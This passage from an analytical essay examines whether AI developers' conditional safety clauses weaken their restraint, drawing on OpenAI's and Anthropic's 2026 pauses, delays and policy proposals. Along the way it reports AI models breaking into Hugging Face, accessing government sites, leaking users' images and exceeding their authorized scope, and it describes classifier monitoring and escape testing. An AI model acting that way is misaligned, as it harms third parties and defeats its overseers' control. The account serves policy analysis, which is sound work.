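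These frameworks appeared at almost the same time because the companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them before the next one, in Paris in February 2025. The deadline doesn't explain the wording, though, and developers do borrow from each other. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track, and describes its own new reports on capabilities and safeguards as parallel to Anthropic's. The competitor clauses appeared first at Anthropic, then at Google DeepMind, then at OpenAI, which is what critics would expect if each company had made the next one's clause easier to write. But companies that face the same competitors could also have arrived at similar wording independently. The published texts can't show which explanation is right, though drafts or testimony from the people who wrote the clauses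 could.

OpenAI's clause, published in April 2025, also cannot have caused most of this conditional wording, because most of it is older. The critics' strongest evidence therefore comes from the months before that. The largest later change was Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which removed a relaxation clause and made weaker commitments from the start.

### A legal framework without the exception

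In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI promises in it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures have reduced that risk enough. The passages on accepting risk and on safeguards contain no exception for a rival's conduct.

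The new document also sets a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework does for severe harm. It defines a risk as systemic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under its law, so if OpenAI relaxed a safeguard under its Preparedness Framework, it would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the new document.

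This constrains OpenAI, but only loosely. OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, and it draws on market analyses and experience with other deployed models when it assesses risk, so a rival's behavior could still influence the result. OpenAI also kept its older document, the Preparedness Framework, which its announcement called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The relaxation clause therefore stayed in force, but outside the document that OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators. The law may have constrained OpenAI in the way critics wanted the industry norm to.

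### No known use of a relaxation clause

No developer is known to have publicly invoked a relaxation clause. Anthropic replaced its competitor clause in February 2026, apparently without having used it. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes under its own clause. Its main safety announcements between August and November 2026 were about stronger safeguards.

This counts against the critics only if the companies could have used the clauses and chose not to. In late November 2026, OpenAI said it had paused training in September without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to Infocom, a Greek technology site. OpenAI's clause requires it to rigorously confirm that its rivals' standards are too low, which it can't do without knowing what those standards are. OpenAI may have left the clause unused because it could not meet that requirement.

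A strict standard of proof was supposed to work this way, so whoever drafted it deserves some credit. The outcome also means that nobody has seen how OpenAI would behave if it had clear proof of a rival's carelessness and a finished model ready for release.

Rivals could also have influenced decisions less visibly, through the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary reviews. OpenAI's employees are better placed than outsiders to notice this, because the framework lets them request, with some exceptions, a summary of the group's recommendation on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Outsiders see only the final decision and the reasons OpenAI chooses to publish.

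### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company considered the document, most of which dates from 2023, unsuited to the systems it was now building. Two events prompted the decision. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in July. OpenAI also concluded that Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

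In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as its first Critical model under the existing framework, and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI described safeguards for Critical capability in the same post, but a post about one model is narrower than a revised policy.

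No rewritten framework seems to have appeared by early December, so the competitor clause is presumably still in force. By then OpenAI had changed many of its practices anyway. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now uses safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their confinement.

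OpenAI therefore missed an expectation it had set for itself, but it also tightened its controls. Neither fits well with the claim that such clauses give companies an excuse. OpenAI did not cite a rival to explain the late update, and it made the new controls stricter when competition would have given it a reason to hurry. But it is harder to hold a company to practices described across a series of posts than to a single policy with numbered thresholds, and the final wording of the new framework could still weaken some of those practices.

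A dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team is more worrying. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported the team's disbanding in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report is right, OpenAI weakened its capacity to assess catastrophic risks without changing its framework. Critics expect this kind of erosion, which published commitments would not reveal. However, no evidence links the reported reorganization to a competitor's safeguards or to the clause.

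### The pauses and delays of 2026

The clearest evidence against the erosion claim is what OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in the second half of 2026.

| Step | Stated reason | Cost | Did the company make it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two-week pause in some training, largest planned run on hold | The breach of Hugging Face and Astra's cyber capability | About two weeks, plus permanent monitoring costs | No |
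| OpenAI, September: pause in training and testing its most capable models | Safety and security work | A competitive cost that OpenAI has not quantified | No |
| OpenAI, autumn: GPT-6.1 Astra held back | More time to meet its safety standards | A planned October release | No |
| Anthropic, recent months: general release of new frontier models on hold | Better filters against misuse | Some delayed launches | No |
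| Anthropic, November: start of a training run postponed | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks | No |
| Anthropic, November: 14-day wait before new frontier models help improve later ones | A first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement | Two weeks of research use per model | No |

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) that was meant to prepare models for deployment. It was short, and OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. The monitoring OpenAI introduced may be a greater burden in the long run. As Constantin explains, classifiers now check every token (a word or piece of a word) that the most capable models process during reinforcement learning, and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because,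 according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

The September pause is harder to measure because, without a start and end date for each affected project, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI lost days or months. TechCrunch asked OpenAI whether the pause was still in effect. According to Infocom, citing TechCrunch, the pause followed a series of incidents. In one, an AI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task and users' images leaked. Others involved unauthorized access to government websites.

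OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to recognize as a sacrifice, because the company had a product to sell. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI held back a finished model while, by its own account, it did not know how careful its rivals were. The relaxation clause did not give OpenAI grounds to release it, because the problem was the model's own behavior.

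### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". No particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. It would wait longer if the results were not good enough by January.

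Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival were three months behind, Anthropic would lose half its lead. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at usually no more than six to twelve months, and six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that. The loss could be somewhat smaller in practice, since staff can prepare data and improve methods during the delay.

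Those figures also show that Anthropic probably did more than its conditional promises required. Anthropic considers itself a few months ahead at most, so it could easily have argued that it lacked the clear lead that would oblige it to delay. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026), which would have made that argument even easier. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors hardly applied either, but the company still delayed.

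Anthropic's voluntary delay is the best piece of evidence against the claim that a conditional policy becomes the most a company will do. It matters more than OpenAI's pauses because no accident had forced Anthropic to delay. Critics can answer that one voluntary delay is not a norm and that Anthropic remains free to skip the next one. They would be right about the policy, but they would be objecting that Anthropic has no obligation to delay, rather than that its restraint has declined.

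The two-week wait is a smaller restraint. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as an experiment that applies to each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the new model for research aimed at making later models more capable. If the company trained such a model every four months, it would do this research without its best model about 12% of the time. It could still use the previous model, so the research would slow by less than 12%.

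Constantin reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of capability work. If the transaction claim were right about Anthropic, its staff should have begun to treat safety work as a burden to share with competitors. The moves don't show what staff think, but they take many people away from capability work, which would be a large sacrifice for a company that regards safety as a bargaining chip.

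### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed in November

Amodei announced the delay in an essay that calls for binding rules on everyone and lists five principles for American legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human direction. The last principle is to pace the frontier, which ABC News explains as blocking the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei wants a federal law to set mainly a minimum, so that states can go further.

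He presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. A company that follows a rule before it is binding, and argues that it should bind everyone, comes close to doing what Hobbes asked of people who can't rely on others. This approach also has an advantage over Anthropic's earlier promises, because legislators can see how much the rule burdens a company that follows it.

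Hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would rather "never" build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They asked other developers to make the same commitment but did not make their own conditional on others agreeing.

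OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. The first threshold would require developers to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behavior, which OpenAI finds harder as models become more capable.

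A shared measure of capability could repair one weakness of conditional promises, which is that companies have no common way to establish that a rival's model has reached a dangerous level. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show whether a rival's safeguards were comparable to OpenAI's. Checking safeguards would take inspectors, and according to Infocom the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

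OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards that would let developers be careful without falling behind. This is how a conditional cooperator reasons, but OpenAI used the argument to ask for rules rather than to relax its safeguards. If governments and rivals refuse, OpenAI could use the same argument to justify less restraint next time.

OpenAI had asked for cooperation before its models caused any of these incidents. In November 2025, it wrote that frontier developers should agree on shared safety principles. By September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it was also saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and recommending international standards, partly to solve collective action problems. In another post, OpenAI promised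 to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support", including standards for when development should slow or stop. The incidents probably made OpenAI's existing appeals more urgent.

### Why the companies may have held back

The pauses rule out the strongest version of the erosion claim, in which a company that has published a condition stops making significant sacrifices on its own. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which these companies would have held back even more without their conditional policies. For example, if Anthropic would have waited twelve weeks under its 2023 pledge, the clauses halved the delay, even though outsiders still saw it as surprising and generous. This can't be checked, because nobody can observe how long Anthropic would have waited under the old pledge.

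Several other things changed at the same time. OpenAI's models had caused embarrassing security incidents, and a company whose system has broken into another firm has good reason to stop and look for the fault, whatever its rivals do. Public pressure had also grown, and politicians were calling for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. A company that expects regulation may want to appear responsible while legislators write the rules.

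Anthropic could afford to wait because it had gone public on 19 November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to ABC News. Other news also affects a single day's price, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. If a reputation for care is worth money to Anthropic, the six-week delay was a smaller sacrifice than its length suggests.

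Amodei openly relies on competition for recruits. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked this, but one episode fits his account. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, as the news agency ANI reported. Neither company needed a matching clause. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, so the episode doesn't show that rivals would match an expensive delay.

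Some observers suspect another commercial motive. Business Today cites accusations that the leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are slowing AI progress, and asks whether their aim is safety or control of the market. A shared limit on the pace of development could preserve the companies' current ranking. That motive explains the proposals better than it explains the pauses, since a leader that stops alone gives its competitors a chance to catch up.

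The companies may not have acted entirely independently, either. OpenAI paused in August and September, and Anthropic postponed its training run in November. Amodei did not cite OpenAI's pauses as a reason, but a conditional cooperator would have found it easier to wait after seeing its main rival do so. The timing fits unconditional restraint and reciprocity equally well.

Most importantly, these episodes involved the safeguards that lose the least value when a rival is careless. OpenAI stopped because its own models had escaped or exceeded their permissions, and Anthropic wanted to secure its weights and improve alignment. Neither company could have relied much on the marginal-risk argument in these cases. Anthropic's decision to hold back releases until its misuse filters improve is the closest to what a relaxation clause is meant for, but nothing suggests that a rival was offering equivalent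 help without safeguards.

Rivals still limit how long Anthropic would delay. Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not specify how long a delay, between six weeks and a full stop, would have to be before competitors' conduct began to decide the matter.

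### Observations that could separate the explanations

January 2027 will provide a useful test. Anthropic has promised to extend the delay if its progress on safety is unsatisfactory. If it does so even after a competitor releases a stronger model, the case that its restraint doesn't depend on rivals will be much stronger than it is now. If Anthropic starts training with the safety work unfinished and cites the competitor as the reason, that would support the claim that companies use rivals as an excuse. Starting on time with the work complete would be uninformative unless the embedded evaluators could confirm that it was complete.

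OpenAI's rewritten framework will provide more evidence. If OpenAI deletes the relaxation clause, researchers could compare its behavior before and after, though incidents and new laws would make the comparison less clear. If OpenAI keeps the clause, it will matter whether the clause sets a fixed date for measuring extra risk, requires the company to restore safeguards and provides for an outside judge.

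The most informative event, and the most dangerous, would be a rival releasing a clearly unprotected model during a period without recent accidents. Researchers could then compare developers that have relaxation clauses with those that don't. Even if every developer with a clause relaxed its safeguards and no other developer did, this would be modest evidence, because there are so few companies. If three of six developers had a clause and three relaxed their safeguards, those two groups would match by chance one time in twenty if the clause had no effect. Companies also choose whether to write such clauses, and those that do may have been readier to relax from the start.

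Internal records would help more than a larger count of cases. If summaries from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group showed that rivals' baseline risk had changed a decision, or that managers had refused to use the clause when staff raised it, researchers would learn how the condition works inside the company. Evaluators with employee-level access could collect such evidence at several companies without publishing commercial secrets, if their contracts let them report their findings.
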